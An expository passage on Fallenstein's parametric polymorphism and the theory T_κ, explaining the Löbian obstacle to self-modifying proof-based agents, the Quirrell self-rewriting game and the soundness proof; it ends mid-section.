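# Parametric polymorphism: trusting an unlimited line of successors with an unspecified number κ

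## Why an agent cannot simply trust a successor that reasons as it does

Parametric polymorphism is a method in mathematical logic by which an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor of its own design, which can approve another, and so on without limit. Benja Fallenstein, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, proposed it in 2012. The main paper on the subject is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published in October 2013. "Tiling" is their word for the unlimited repetition of one design. (Programmers use the name "parametric polymorphism" for something else, code that works alike on every type of data.)

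The method is meant to overcome the "Löbian obstacle" of the title. An agent that reasons in a formal theory cannot rely on whatever its successor proves in that same theory, at least not in the straightforward way. This follows from a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

### Agents that act only on proofs

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can check. The standard theory of whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include induction for every formula of the language. Let T be the theory the agents start with. T is at least as strong as PA, and it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

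Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be coded as numbers, and a claim about proofs becomes a claim of arithmetic. For a theory S and a formula φ, □_S⌜φ⌝ is the arithmetical statement that S proves φ. Such statements let an agent reason, inside T, about the proofs that another agent might find.

The agent has a goal, G. The symbol ∅ stands for a harmless default, the outcome in which nothing of importance happens. The agent obeys a licensing rule:

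Perform an action b only after finding a proof that b leads to G or ∅.

If the agent finds no such proof, it does nothing, which yields ∅. This rule may leave the agent idle forever, but the agent will never do harm as long as its theory is sound.

Building another agent is also an action, and the same rule covers it. Suppose the parent considers building a successor that obeys the licensing rule and looks for its proofs in a theory S. The parent can read the successor's source code, and from the code it can prove:

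(1) If the successor performs b, then □_S⌜b leads to G or ∅⌝.

To license the construction, though, the parent needs a statement about what will happen in the world:

(2) If the successor performs b, then b leads to G or ∅.

To get from (1) to (2) the parent needs to remove the box, and for that it needs a further premise:

(3) □_S⌜φ⌝ → φ, where φ is the sentence "b leads to G or ∅".

It needs (3) for every action b in the successor's repertoire. The full collection of such sentences, one for each formula φ, is the soundness schema for S. (Logicians call it a reflection principle.)

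A human designer who believes the theorems of S will also believe, without noticing the step, that an agent which acts on theorems of S acts safely. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) centers on the contrast between this informal argument and the agent's formal one. The agent in the paper has a fallback policy instead of a goal G. An untrusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and performs the fallback action if the check fails. To justify rewriting itself into a new agent of this kind, it must prove that the new agent never does worse than the new agent's own fallback, and this proof requires the soundness schema for the new agent's theory. So the problem does not depend on the particular choice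 of G and ∅. Fallenstein and Soares also find it in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that nobody expects a real machine to reason about the physical world by formal proof alone. They defend the model on the grounds that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it when it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version.

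### Löb's theorem

If the successor reasons exactly as the parent does, then S is T, and the parent must prove the soundness schema for T within T itself. The schema is true because T is sound, but this does not guarantee that T can prove it.

Löb's theorem came out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952, about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb's answer, three years later, was more general:

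If a theory S containing PA proves □_S⌜φ⌝ → φ, then S already proves φ.

The proof is short enough to give. It uses three facts about provability. If S proves a sentence, then S proves that it proves it. S proves that whenever an implication and its antecedent are both provable, so is the consequent. And S proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives the theorem from these as follows, with □ short for provability in S:

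1. Assume that S proves □φ → φ. By a standard construction, the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B for which S proves that B holds if and only if □B → φ.
2. S therefore proves B → (□B → φ). Applying the facts about provability to this implication, S proves □B → (□□B → □φ).
3. S also proves □B → □□B, and so it proves □B → □φ.
4. Together with the assumption, this gives □B → φ. But that is the condition to which B is equivalent, so S proves B.
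5. Since S proves B, it proves □B. From □B and □B → φ it then proves φ.

Nothing in the argument depends on what φ is about.

When φ is "0 = 1", the soundness schema gives "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since S refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent within S to "S does not prove 0 = 1", the usual arithmetical statement that S is consistent, abbreviated Con(S). By Löb's theorem, if S proves Con(S), then S proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this strength therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so no such theory can prove every instance of its own soundness schema.

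Löb's theorem also prevents the agent from relying only on the cases it cares about, such as "b leads to G or ∅", and ignoring cases like 0 = 1. T proves (3) for a given action b only if T already proves, without reference to the successor, that b leads to G or ∅. The parent needs (3) for every action the successor might take, so T would have to prove that all of them are safe, even the reckless ones. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, the corresponding theorem would be that the new fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies.

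Adding the schema as axioms does not help either. One can use the diagonal lemma to write a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, but that theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the licensing rule would permit any action.

Fallenstein and Soares give an informal example, the procrastination paradox, to show that the danger is not peculiar to formal proof. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait and face the same choice tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow's agent, which reasons as it does, will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent decides to wait. It reasons the same way every day, and the button is never pressed. The agent's complete trust in its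 own future reasoning defeats its goal, and the example does not rely on an incompleteness theorem. An agent based on an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button.

### Why the parent cannot predict the successor instead

The parent could get around (3) if it could work out in advance that the successor will perform b, because it could then look for its own proof that b is safe. An agent that reasons in T can repeat any proof in T, so the parent would have the proof itself and would never need to infer φ from the mere existence of a proof of φ. Löb's theorem rules out general reliance on proofs that the agent has not seen.

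A successor worth building may be cleverer than its parent, have more time and memory, or act on observations that nobody has made yet. Even without any gain in intelligence, there are soon too many possibilities to plan for. An agent that receives one of ten possible observations a day faces ten billion possible histories after ten days. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls agents "Vingean" (after the novelist Vernor Vinge) if they can choose an action before planning all their later ones, and treats this ability as necessary for any reasoner with bounded resources. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post on the same problem, a parent that merely models its successor's decisions cannot rule out a bad one unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the parent, which would defeat most of the purpose of building it.

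So the parent has to argue in general terms about all the actions the successor might license, and for that it needs the soundness schema. Nik Weaver similarly observes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine considering a change to its own source code cannot affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it used before the change. The problem can therefore arise without a new or better machine, even when an agent relies on its own past reasoning. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes only the result in a notebook, and consults the notebook a week later. Knowing its own habits, the agent can conclude that it must have proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.

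### A finite supply of stronger theories

T cannot prove its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can prove it for T. The simplest way to get one is to add the schema to T as axioms. Let T+1 be T together with the axiom □_T⌜φ⌝ → φ for every formula φ. Likewise, let T+(n+1) be T+n together with the soundness schema for T+n. When φ has a free variable, the axiom is that for every number k, if the theory proves φ(k), then φ(k).

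All of these theories are sound. If everything that T+n proves is true, then each new axiom "if T+n proves φ, then φ" is also true, so T+(n+1) has only true axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* extends the same reasoning to infinite levels of the hierarchy.

Suppose the parent uses the theory T+3 and the successor uses T+2. The parent proves (1) from the successor's code, with T+2 in place of S. Its axioms include (3) for T+2, so it can infer (2) and may build the successor. The parent does not need to examine any agent that the successor later builds, because building an agent is an action that the successor must license by a proof in T+2. By the same argument, the successor can license an agent that uses T+1, and that agent can license one that uses T. The chain ends with this last agent, which can still act in the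 world but cannot license another agent that uses T, because it has no soundness schema for T.

Starting with a stronger theory allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC as the base theory and consider an agent that starts seven levels above it, which can rewrite itself seven times. One could also start with T+ω, the theory that contains the axioms of every T+n. It proves the soundness schema for each T+n but not for itself, so the successor must use T+n for some finite n, and the countdown starts from there. Starting at a larger infinite ordinal doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

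The chain's second defect is that each agent is mathematically weaker than the one that built it. This happens from the first step and would matter even if seven rewrites were enough. Let T be PA. PA+1 has the axiom "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so it proves Con(PA), which PA does not. As a contrived example, take a machine that searches through all the proofs of PA and floods the building if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Switching it on is safe because PA is consistent. A parent with PA+1 can prove this and may switch the machine on. Its successor, with PA, has to leave it off, although the design of the two agents is otherwise the same.

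The loss goes well beyond consistency statements. Goodstein's theorem, which concerns sequences of whole numbers that grow enormously before they fall back to zero, is provable in PA+1 but not in PA. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied such hierarchies long before anyone applied them to agents, and extended them to infinite levels. Feferman proved, as *Feferman Completeness* recounts, that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some level, given the version of the schema that covers all numbers at once and a suitable way of describing the infinite levels. A line of agents that steps down the hierarchy loses such strength with every generation, whereas a self-improving agent would ideally gain strength, or at least keep what it has.

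### Models and nonstandard numbers

Fallenstein's proposed repair depends on the distinction between what is true of the ordinary numbers and what a theory can prove about them. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol of the language, in which all the axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, called the standard numbers. Soundness, as defined above, means that every theorem is true in this model.

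PA has other models too, which we can show using Con(PA). By Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from the incompleteness theorems), a theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. PA does not prove Con(PA), so Con(PA) is false in some model of PA. That model must contain an object that satisfies the formula "x is the code of a proof in PA of 0 = 1". PA proves, for each standard number, that it does not satisfy this formula. The object is therefore an extra element, larger than all the standard numbers, called a nonstandard number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives essentially this argument, using Gödel's own unprovable sentence instead of Con(PA).

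A theory can be consistent without being sound. PA together with the negation of Con(PA) has a model, so it is consistent, yet it proves that there is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. An agent that reasoned in this theory could approve a plan to wait until a search for that proof succeeds, and would wait forever. A parent therefore needs to know more about its successor's theory than that it is consistent.

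A theory that extends T, perhaps in a larger language, is a conservative extension of T if it proves no new sentences in the language of T. For example, adding a new constant symbol with no axioms about it gives a conservative extension. T+1 is not conservative over T, because it proves Con(T), and the chain from T+3 down to T loses strength at each step for the same reason. Fallenstein's proposal lets every generation keep the same theory by moving the countdown into a number κ whose value the axioms do not specify.

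## The first attempts: a self-rewriting game and a number called K

Fallenstein published the idea in August 2012 in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The problem comes from a talk in which Yudkowsky asked how an AI could, despite Löb's theorem, replace itself with a better one that believes in as much mathematics as the original. Fallenstein knew only one trick for getting around impossibility proofs of this sort and tried it on a simplified version of the problem. The proof in the post was wrong, and the first repair also had a gap. Both mistakes help explain features of the later theory that can otherwise look arbitrary.

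### Professor Quirrell's game

The simplified problem is a game against Professor Quirrell, a teacher from the Harry Potter books. The player starts with a score of one. Quirrell chooses a computer program and shows the player its source code, and the player then has three options:

- Take the winnings. The game ends and the player keeps the score.
- Self-destruct. The game ends and the player loses everything.
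- Double down. The score doubles and a new round begins.

After the player doubles down, Quirrell presents another program, and the program from the previous round chooses what to do in the player's place.

Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can. The player must therefore accept (that is, double down on) only programs that never self-destruct. Those programs must also accept only programs that never self-destruct, and so on without end. Accepting a program represents building a successor, and taking the winnings represents the harmless default ∅.

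The game deliberately leaves out the problem of comparing how much good an agent would do before and after a rewrite. If the programs had other choices to make, the player would have to judge how well a new program makes them and how well it judges its own successors. In the game, a program is either safe or unsafe. A commenter asked whether a player might reasonably accept a coin flip between a huge score and self-destruction. Fallenstein answered that the kind of solution wanted here requires assuming that no score is worth such a risk.

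The chain of ever weaker theories reappears here. Fallenstein writes PA(n) for PA+n, the theory n levels above PA, and defines a program AI(n) for each n. Given a program p, AI(n) searches the first 3↑↑↑3 theorems of PA(n). (3↑↑↑3 is far too large to write out in digits.) If "p is safe" is among these theorems, AI(n) doubles down. Otherwise, it takes the winnings.

Suppose AI(7) is in control and Quirrell shows it AI(6). Since PA(7) contains the soundness schema for PA(6), AI(7) can trust AI(6) and doubles down. It cannot trust a copy of itself this way, so if Quirrell shows it one, it takes the winnings. Even if a kindly Quirrell offers AI(7), AI(6) and so on down to AI(0), the score doubles only eight times, to 256. If he then offers another copy of AI(0), the game ends because AI(0), as Fallenstein puts it, "has run out of math to believe in".

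### Safety for K steps

Fallenstein's way out begins by counting rounds. A program p is safe for n steps if Quirrell cannot bring about a self-destruction within n rounds, starting with the round that p controls. Formally, there must be no number m with 0 < m ≤ n and no sequence of programs p₀, p₁, ..., pₘ, beginning with p₀ = p, in which each program accepts the next until pₘ₋₁ self-destructs on being shown pₘ. Every program is safe for zero steps, and a program is safe without qualification if it is safe for n steps for every n. The definition yields a simple rule:

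(4) If p never self-destructs, and accepts only programs that are safe for n steps, then p is safe for n+1 steps.

Next, Fallenstein adds a constant K to the language of PA, as the name of some number, and defines a theory PA_K. It consists of PA together with the following axiom for every sentence C in which K does not occur:

If PA(K) proves C, then C.

The notation is confusing because PA(K) is level K of the old hierarchy, whatever K is, while PA_K is the new theory. One commenter confused the two and objected that Löb's theorem makes any theory that asserts its own soundness inconsistent. But PA_K asserts the soundness of PA(K), not its own. If K is 5, for example, its axioms state the soundness of PA(5), and PA(6) already has those axioms.

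So replacing K with 5 throughout a proof in PA_K gives a proof in PA(6), and replacing it with n gives a proof in PA(n+1). A single proof in PA_K thus yields infinitely many proofs, one at each level of the hierarchy.

The program AI_K searches the first 3↑↑↑3 theorems of PA_K for "p is safe for K steps" and doubles down if it finds that sentence. If it does find it, then for every n, PA(n+1) proves that p is safe for n steps. All these theories are sound, so p really is safe for n steps. This half of the argument correctly shows that AI_K accepts only safe programs.

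The other half was to show that AI_K accepts itself, which requires PA_K to prove that AI_K is safe for K steps. By rule (4), it is enough to prove that, if K > 0, every program AI_K accepts is safe for K−1 steps. Fallenstein argued roughly as follows. If AI_K accepts p, there is a proof in PA_K that p is safe for K steps. Replacing K with K−1 in that proof gives a proof in PA(K), one level above PA(K−1), that p is safe for K−1 steps. By the axioms of PA_K, whatever PA(K) proves is true, so p is safe for K−1 steps.

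The commenter vi21maobk9vp could not follow the argument at this point and suspected that it relied on PA_K trusting itself. While writing out an explanation, Fallenstein found a different fault. The substitution was defined only for specific numbers, where one substitutes n by writing its numeral wherever K occurs, but K−1 is an expression whose value depends on K. If K is 6, the proof in PA(K) ends in the sentence "p is safe for 5 steps", and if K is 100, it ends in "p is safe for 99 steps". Each axiom of PA_K concerns one fixed sentence without K, so no single axiom covers all these cases. The sentence "p is safe for K−1 steps" would cover them, but it contains K, so the schema does not apply to it.

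### A theory that quotes itself

A day after the first post, Fallenstein sketched a repair under the title *How to cheat Löb’s Theorem*. The sketch drops the hierarchy PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on, and replaces PA_K with a theory called PPT, for "parametric polymorphism trick". PPT consists of PA, in the language with K, and an axiom for every sentence C of that language, including those in which K occurs:

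(5) If K > 0 and PPT proves C, then C′.

Here C′ is the sentence C with K−1 written in place of K. The diagonal lemma allows the axioms to refer to the theory they belong to. The change from K to K−1 is now part of how the axiom is written, and it does not require a definite value for K. When C is "p is safe for K steps", the axiom is that if K > 0 and PPT proves that p is safe for K steps, then p is safe for K−1 steps. PA_K could not make this inference.

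PPT comes close to the kind of theory that Löb's theorem rules out. K does not occur in the sentence 0 = 1, so for this sentence C and C′ are the same, and the axiom is "if K > 0 and PPT proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If PPT also proved K > 0, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. But PPT does not prove K > 0, because nothing in it excludes K = 0. For that value, the condition K > 0 fails in every instance of (5), so all these axioms are trivially true. Fallenstein shows by induction that the axioms are true for every ordinary value of K.

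A commenter on the first post suggested replacing the special constant K with an ordinary number variable, which PA already has. The proposal was a schema for formulas F with a variable N: for every N, if the theory proves F(N+1), then F(N). The commenter soon saw that this fails when F(N) is "N > 3", because the theory proves 4 > 3 and the schema then yields 3 > 3. The corresponding mistake with K would have to start from a proof of K > 3, which PPT does not have, because K > 3 is false when K is 0. PPT can prove a sentence about K only if the sentence holds for every ordinary value of K, so moving from K to K−1 is harmless as long as K is not 0.

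### Speaking of all programs at once

The sketch promised that the new program would accept itself. Below this Fallenstein then added: "Now again unsure whether I can show this. Argh." Schema (5) supplies a separate axiom for each sentence, and therefore a separate axiom for each program p. The argument needs one statement about all of them:

(6) If K > 0, every program p for which PPT has a proof of "p is safe for K steps" is safe for K−1 steps.

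PPT contains every individual case of (6) but does not prove the general statement, because a proof can use only finitely many axioms. Similarly, PA can prove of each number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove Con(PA). This gap matters in the game because a program cannot determine in advance which programs Quirrell will show to its successor.

Fallenstein closed the gap by allowing the formula C to have a free variable x. The schema becomes:

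For all x, if K > 0 and PPT proves C(x), then C′(x).

Here, "PPT proves C(x)" means that PPT proves the sentence we get by putting the numeral for x into C. If x is 12, that sentence is C(12). Outside the quotation, x is still an ordinary variable that a proof can generalize over. Programs have code numbers just as formulas do, so (6) is now an axiom, the one for the formula "x is safe for K steps". The proof that the axioms are true needs only a small change, because every ordinary number has a numeral.

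Free variables would also have fixed PA_K. With one variable for the program and another for the number of steps, a single axiom of PA_K would cover both "p is safe for 5 steps" and "p is safe for 99 steps", and one could then substitute K−1 for the number of steps. PPT is simpler because it involves only one theory.

### How the program comes to accept itself

Fallenstein posted the completed argument on 22 August 2012. From here on, PPT means the theory with free variables. Let A be the program that, given p, searches the first 3↑↑↑3 theorems of PPT for "p is safe for K steps". If A finds this sentence, it doubles down. Otherwise, it takes the winnings.

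A is safe, for much the same reason as AI_K. If A accepts p, then "p is safe for K steps" is a theorem of PPT and therefore true for every ordinary value of K. So p is safe for one step, for two steps, and for any other number. This argument is ours, made from outside the theory. For A to accept itself, PPT must prove that A is safe for K steps, and the proof runs as follows:

1. It is plain from the source code of A that, for all p, if A accepts p, then PPT proves "p is safe for K steps". PPT can prove this without simulating A's enormous search.
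2. By (6), if K > 0 and there is such a proof, p is safe for K−1 steps.
3. So if K > 0, every program that A accepts is safe for K−1 steps.
4. A never self-destructs, since its code provides only for doubling down and taking the winnings. By rule (4), if K > 0, A is safe for K steps.
5. If K = 0, A is safe for K steps because every program is safe for zero steps.
6. Either way, A is safe for K steps.

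The proof is short, so its conclusion appears well within the first 3↑↑↑3 theorems in any reasonable listing of the theorems of PPT. When Quirrell shows A its own source code, A finds the theorem and doubles down. The copy does the same in the next round, and the score keeps doubling as long as Quirrell offers A.

Step 2 loses one step of safety when it removes the quotation, so it never infers a sentence about K from the provability of that same sentence, and Löb's theorem does not block the proof. Rule (4) then restores the lost step, because A itself uses one round before its successor gets control. The chain from AI(7) down to AI(0) lost one level with each new program, but here the loss happens inside the proof, and the program and its theory stay the same.

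The argument also does not depend on how many theorems A examines, because Step 1 uses only the fact that some proof exists whenever A accepts p. A therefore accepts a version of itself that searches the first 4↑↑↑↑4 theorems, far more than A searches. That version may accept programs whose safety proofs lie beyond A's limit. So A can trust a successor to make decisions A could not have reached itself, which is what the original problem required.

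Fallenstein was cautious about how much this achieved and thought the trick might be one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already tried and found inadequate. In the first post, Fallenstein concedes that the proof depends on the rounds of the game more than one would like, and that the idea might not carry over to an agent that maximizes expected utility. The worry is reasonable because "K steps" has an obvious meaning in the game, where every acceptance uses up exactly one round, but an ordinary goal has no such count.

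### The borrowed name

The programming term "parametric polymorphism" goes back to Christopher Strachey's *Fundamental Concepts in Programming Languages* (2000), the published text of lectures from a summer school in Copenhagen in August 1967. A typical example is a function that reverses a list. It never inspects the items, so the same code works for lists of numbers, words, or other lists. The type of the items is a parameter that the code leaves open.

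Fallenstein saw the same pattern in many answers to diagonal arguments, the family of proofs that includes Cantor's on infinite sets and Gödel's on incompleteness. These answers usually replace one object with a hierarchy, such as larger and larger infinities, the theories PA(n), or truth predicates that each apply only to the language below them. Fallenstein suggested, while calling the idea fuzzy, that one can often go a little further with objects that in some sense belong to several levels of the hierarchy at once.

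The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, shows how this works. In Alonzo Church's simple theory of types, a function cannot take itself as its argument, because a function always has a higher type than its argument. In a polymorphic version of the theory, one can read the same identity function at two types, as an operation on objects and as an operation on such operations. The expression "identity applied to identity" then makes sense, because the function at the higher type takes the one at the lower type as its argument, and neither applies to itself.

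A proof in PPT is likewise one text with many readings, one for each value of K. With K = 6, the axioms state that whatever PPT proves is true when K = 5, and with K = 5, they state the same about K = 4. PPT therefore refers to itself, but always with a lower value of K. Fallenstein expected similar constructions elsewhere, for example in programming languages. If a reasonably powerful language guarantees that every program halts, its own interpreter can't be written in it. With a constant K, though, one interpreter file might have a different meaning for each value of K, so that when read with K = n+1 it correctly runs programs read with K = n.

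### Programs that recognize themselves

A simpler way to do well in Quirrell's game uses a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code. Such a program can compare any newcomer with itself, accept exactly those programs it proves equivalent to itself, and keep doubling down on copies without using K. Wei Dai, another commenter, found a more flexible version that accepts successors that search through more proofs. Yudkowsky objected that these solutions treat "modify myself" and "do something in the world" as different kinds of decision. An agent might build a copy of itself out of transistors, as it might build any other machine, and the special rule about rewrites would not apply to that copy. He still thought the approach worth exploring. Fallenstein separately objected that it seems very limiting to require that a better successor never do anything its parent would not do. The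 game does not settle whether parametric polymorphism is better than quining, and Fallenstein at first had no example of a problem that parametric polymorphism solves but quining does not.

A commenter called Giles proposed an intermediate condition, quasi-safety. A program is quasi-safe if it does not self-destruct at once, PA proves that it does not do so after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it does not do so after two steps, and so on. *Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, develops the idea in a similar game, where a program is good if it accepts an offer of chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the provably good successors is good by definition. This is easy to prove, so the program accepts itself, and it never has to infer that a provable statement is true.

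The 2025 post also gives a case where this fails. The program rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because it cannot get from the first proof to the second. A can handle the corresponding case in Quirrell's game. Suppose that program B accepts p whenever PPT proves the sentence "PPT proves that p is safe for K steps", and otherwise takes the winnings. K occurs in that sentence only inside a quotation, as part of a code number, so substituting K−1 for K leaves the sentence unchanged. If K > 0, one use of the schema therefore shows that PPT proves p safe for K steps, and a second shows that p is safe for K−1 steps. By rule (4), B is safe for K steps, so A accepts it.

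## The theory T_κ and the proof that it is true for every ordinary value of κ

Program A accepts a copy of itself because PPT proves that the copy is safe for K steps. This is reassuring only if PPT's theorems are true, and there is some reason to doubt that they are, because PPT's axioms refer to its own proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff restate the construction for any starting theory T that is at least as strong as PA and true of the ordinary numbers. They call the constant κ and the resulting theory T_κ, so PPT is the case in which T is PA.

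### The schema

The language of T_κ is the language of T with κ added. Its axioms are those of T and, for every formula φ(x) of the larger language, the sentence

(7) ∀x: (κ > 0 ∧ □⌜φ(x̄)⌝) → φ(x)[κ\κ−1]

From here on, □ without a subscript means provability in T_κ. In words, the axiom is that for every number x, if κ is greater than zero and T_κ proves that φ holds of x, then φ with κ−1 in place of κ holds of x.

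The bar over the x means that, as in PPT, the quoted sentence contains the numeral for x. One variable is enough, because a single number can code a pair or a longer list. The brackets at the end mean that κ−1 replaces κ wherever κ occurs in φ. PA has no minus sign, so "κ−1" abbreviates "the number just before κ". No number comes before 0, but this does not matter, because the condition κ > 0 fails when κ is 0.

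T_κ is a single theory, not a family of theories with one for each value of κ. Its proofs are strings of symbols, and κ is one of the symbols, so a computer can check a proof without being given the value of κ. Whether T_κ proves a given sentence therefore does not depend on that value. Fallenstein's first attempt, PA_K, differed in this respect because its axioms referred to PA(K), a theory that changes with K.

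κ does not occur in □⌜φ(x̄)⌝, even when it occurs in φ, because the corner quotes stand for a code number. For example, the formula "κ is even", which has no x, has the axiom "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves 'κ is even', then κ−1 is even". Substituting 15 for κ leaves the quoted formula unchanged and gives "if 15 > 0 and T_κ proves 'κ is even', then 14 is even".

This point answers a reader's objection to *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*. If κ does not occur in φ, substituting 15 for κ in the axiom gives, in effect, "if T_κ proves φ, then φ". The result looks like a theory with its own soundness schema, and any such theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein replied that the sentences produced by the substitution are about T_κ, which does not contain them. A theory that has them as axioms is related to T_κ as PA+1 is to PA.

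### How the axioms can refer to their own theory

The axioms in (7) mention provability in T_κ, which depends on what the axioms of T_κ are. We can construct the theory explicitly, which shows that this circularity is harmless.

To talk about a theory in arithmetic, we need a formula α(y) that is true of exactly the codes of its axioms. Given α, it is routine to write "there is a proof of φ from the axioms that α picks out". For T_κ, the axioms that α picks out must themselves refer to α. The method for arranging this is the one behind the diagonal lemma. It relies on a fact that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* puts at the center of the proof: substituting a numeral for a variable is a purely mechanical operation, and so is the corresponding operation on code numbers. Arithmetic can therefore describe it. The construction has four steps:

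1. Write a formula D(v, y) that is true when y codes an axiom of T, or when y codes a sentence of the form (7) in which □ means "provable from the axioms picked out by F". Here F is the formula that results from taking the formula with code v and putting the numeral for v in place of its variable v.
2. D is itself a formula, so it has a code number, d.
3. Put the numeral for d in place of v in D. Call the result α(y).
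4. In α(y), F is the result of taking the formula with code d, which is D, and putting in the numeral for d. By step 3, this is α itself.

So α picks out the axioms of T together with all the sentences (7) in which □ means provability from the axioms that α picks out. A program can check from a sentence's form alone whether it is an axiom of T_κ, so we can list the axioms without knowing what T_κ proves.

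Writing down such a theory does not show that it is true, because we can write down the theory with its own unrestricted soundness schema in the same way, and that theory is inconsistent.

### From κ steps to κ−1 steps

When φ(x) is "x is safe for κ steps", the schema gives the counterpart of (6), on which A's argument for accepting itself depends:

(8) For every program p, if κ > 0 and T_κ proves "p is safe for κ steps", then p is safe for κ−1 steps.

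Suppose κ is 6. By axiom (8), if T_κ proves p safe for κ steps, using axioms that do not specify κ, then p is safe for five steps. Such a program is also safe for six steps, or any larger ordinary number, because every theorem of T_κ is true for every ordinary value of κ, as the next part shows. The axiom's conclusion is deliberately weaker than the truth. If it were that p is safe for κ steps, and the other axioms likewise kept κ instead of changing it to κ−1, the soundness proof below would no longer work.

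### The soundness proof

A sentence is "true at n" if it is true of the standard numbers when κ names n. We want to prove that, for every standard number n, all the axioms of T_κ are true at n. The axioms of T are true because T is sound. If we also want induction for formulas that contain κ, it follows from ordinary induction with κ as a fixed parameter.

The axiom for "κ is even" illustrates the proof. At 0 the axiom is true because κ > 0 fails. At 1 it is true because its conclusion, "0 is even", is true. At 2 its conclusion is "1 is even", which is false, so the axiom is true there only if T_κ does not prove "κ is even". If all the axioms of T_κ are true at 1, then so are all its theorems. Since "κ is even" is false at 1, it is not a theorem, so the axiom is true at 2.

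The general proof is by induction on n. It is Fallenstein's argument from *How to cheat Löb’s Theorem*, in slightly more detail.

The case n = 0 is empty, as it was for PPT, because every instance of (7) has the condition κ > 0.

For the step from n to n+1, assume that all the axioms of T_κ are true at n. Take any formula φ and any number m, and suppose that "T_κ proves φ(m̄)" is true at n+1. We have to show that φ(m̄)[κ\κ−1] is true at n+1.

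1. κ does not occur in the sentence "T_κ proves φ(m̄)", so its truth does not depend on the value of κ. It is true of the standard numbers only if some standard number codes a proof of φ(m̄). Decoding this number gives an actual proof, a finite list of sentences that ends with φ(m̄).
2. Every axiom in this proof is true at n, by assumption, and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths. So φ(m̄) is true at n.
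3. When κ names n+1, κ−1 names n. So φ(m̄)[κ\κ−1] makes the same claim at n+1 as φ(m̄) makes at n, and is therefore true at n+1.

This holds for every φ and every m, so all the axioms are true at n+1, which completes the induction.

The proof in the second step may use the schema (7), perhaps many times. This is fine because the assumption covers all the axioms of T_κ at n, including the instances of the schema. But the argument depends on the change from κ to κ−1. Without it, we would need φ(m̄) to be true at n+1, and so would have to assume that the axioms are true at n+1, which is what we are trying to prove.

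It follows that T_κ is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false for every value n of κ and so T_κ cannot prove it. The case n = 0 is enough to prove consistency. In any model of T, we can let κ name 0, which makes all the new axioms trivially true. So T_κ is consistent whenever T is, even if T is not sound.

A needs more than consistency, though. When κ is 0, "p is safe for κ steps" is true of every program, including one that self-destructs immediately. A can rely on this theorem only because it is also true when κ is 1, 2, 3 and so on.

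T_κ cannot prove this result about itself, because it would then also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The proof uses the notion of truth at n for all sentences at once, and when T is PA, Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that no formula in the language of T_κ expresses this notion. We can carry out the proof in a stronger theory, such as ordinary set theory. The proof gives an agent's designers a reason to let the agent act on theorems of T_κ, and the agent itself never needs to use the proof.

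### Where the proof needs the standard numbers

The same proof would fail at its first step in a nonstandard model of T, because the sentence "T_κ proves φ(m̄)" can be true in such a model even if no actual proof exists. A nonstandard element may satisfy the formula "x codes a proof of φ(m̄)", but we cannot decode it into a finite list of sentences.

The free variable in (7) causes another difficulty. The axiom is about every x, and the proof deals with this by taking one number m at a time and considering the sentence φ(m̄). This covers every standard number, since each has a numeral. But a nonstandard element has no numeral, so there is no actual sentence φ(x̄) whose truth we could transfer from n to n+1.

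The induction also covers only standard values of κ, because we can reach every standard number, but no nonstandard number, from 0 in finitely many steps.

### Where Löb's theorem stops

T_κ contains PA, so Löb's theorem applies to it: if T_κ proves □⌜φ⌝ → φ, then it proves φ. We already know that no contradiction follows, but it is worth seeing how the derivation fails. Let φ be κ-free, meaning that κ does not occur in it. Substituting κ−1 then changes nothing, and the schema gives

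(9) If κ > 0, then (□⌜φ⌝ → φ).

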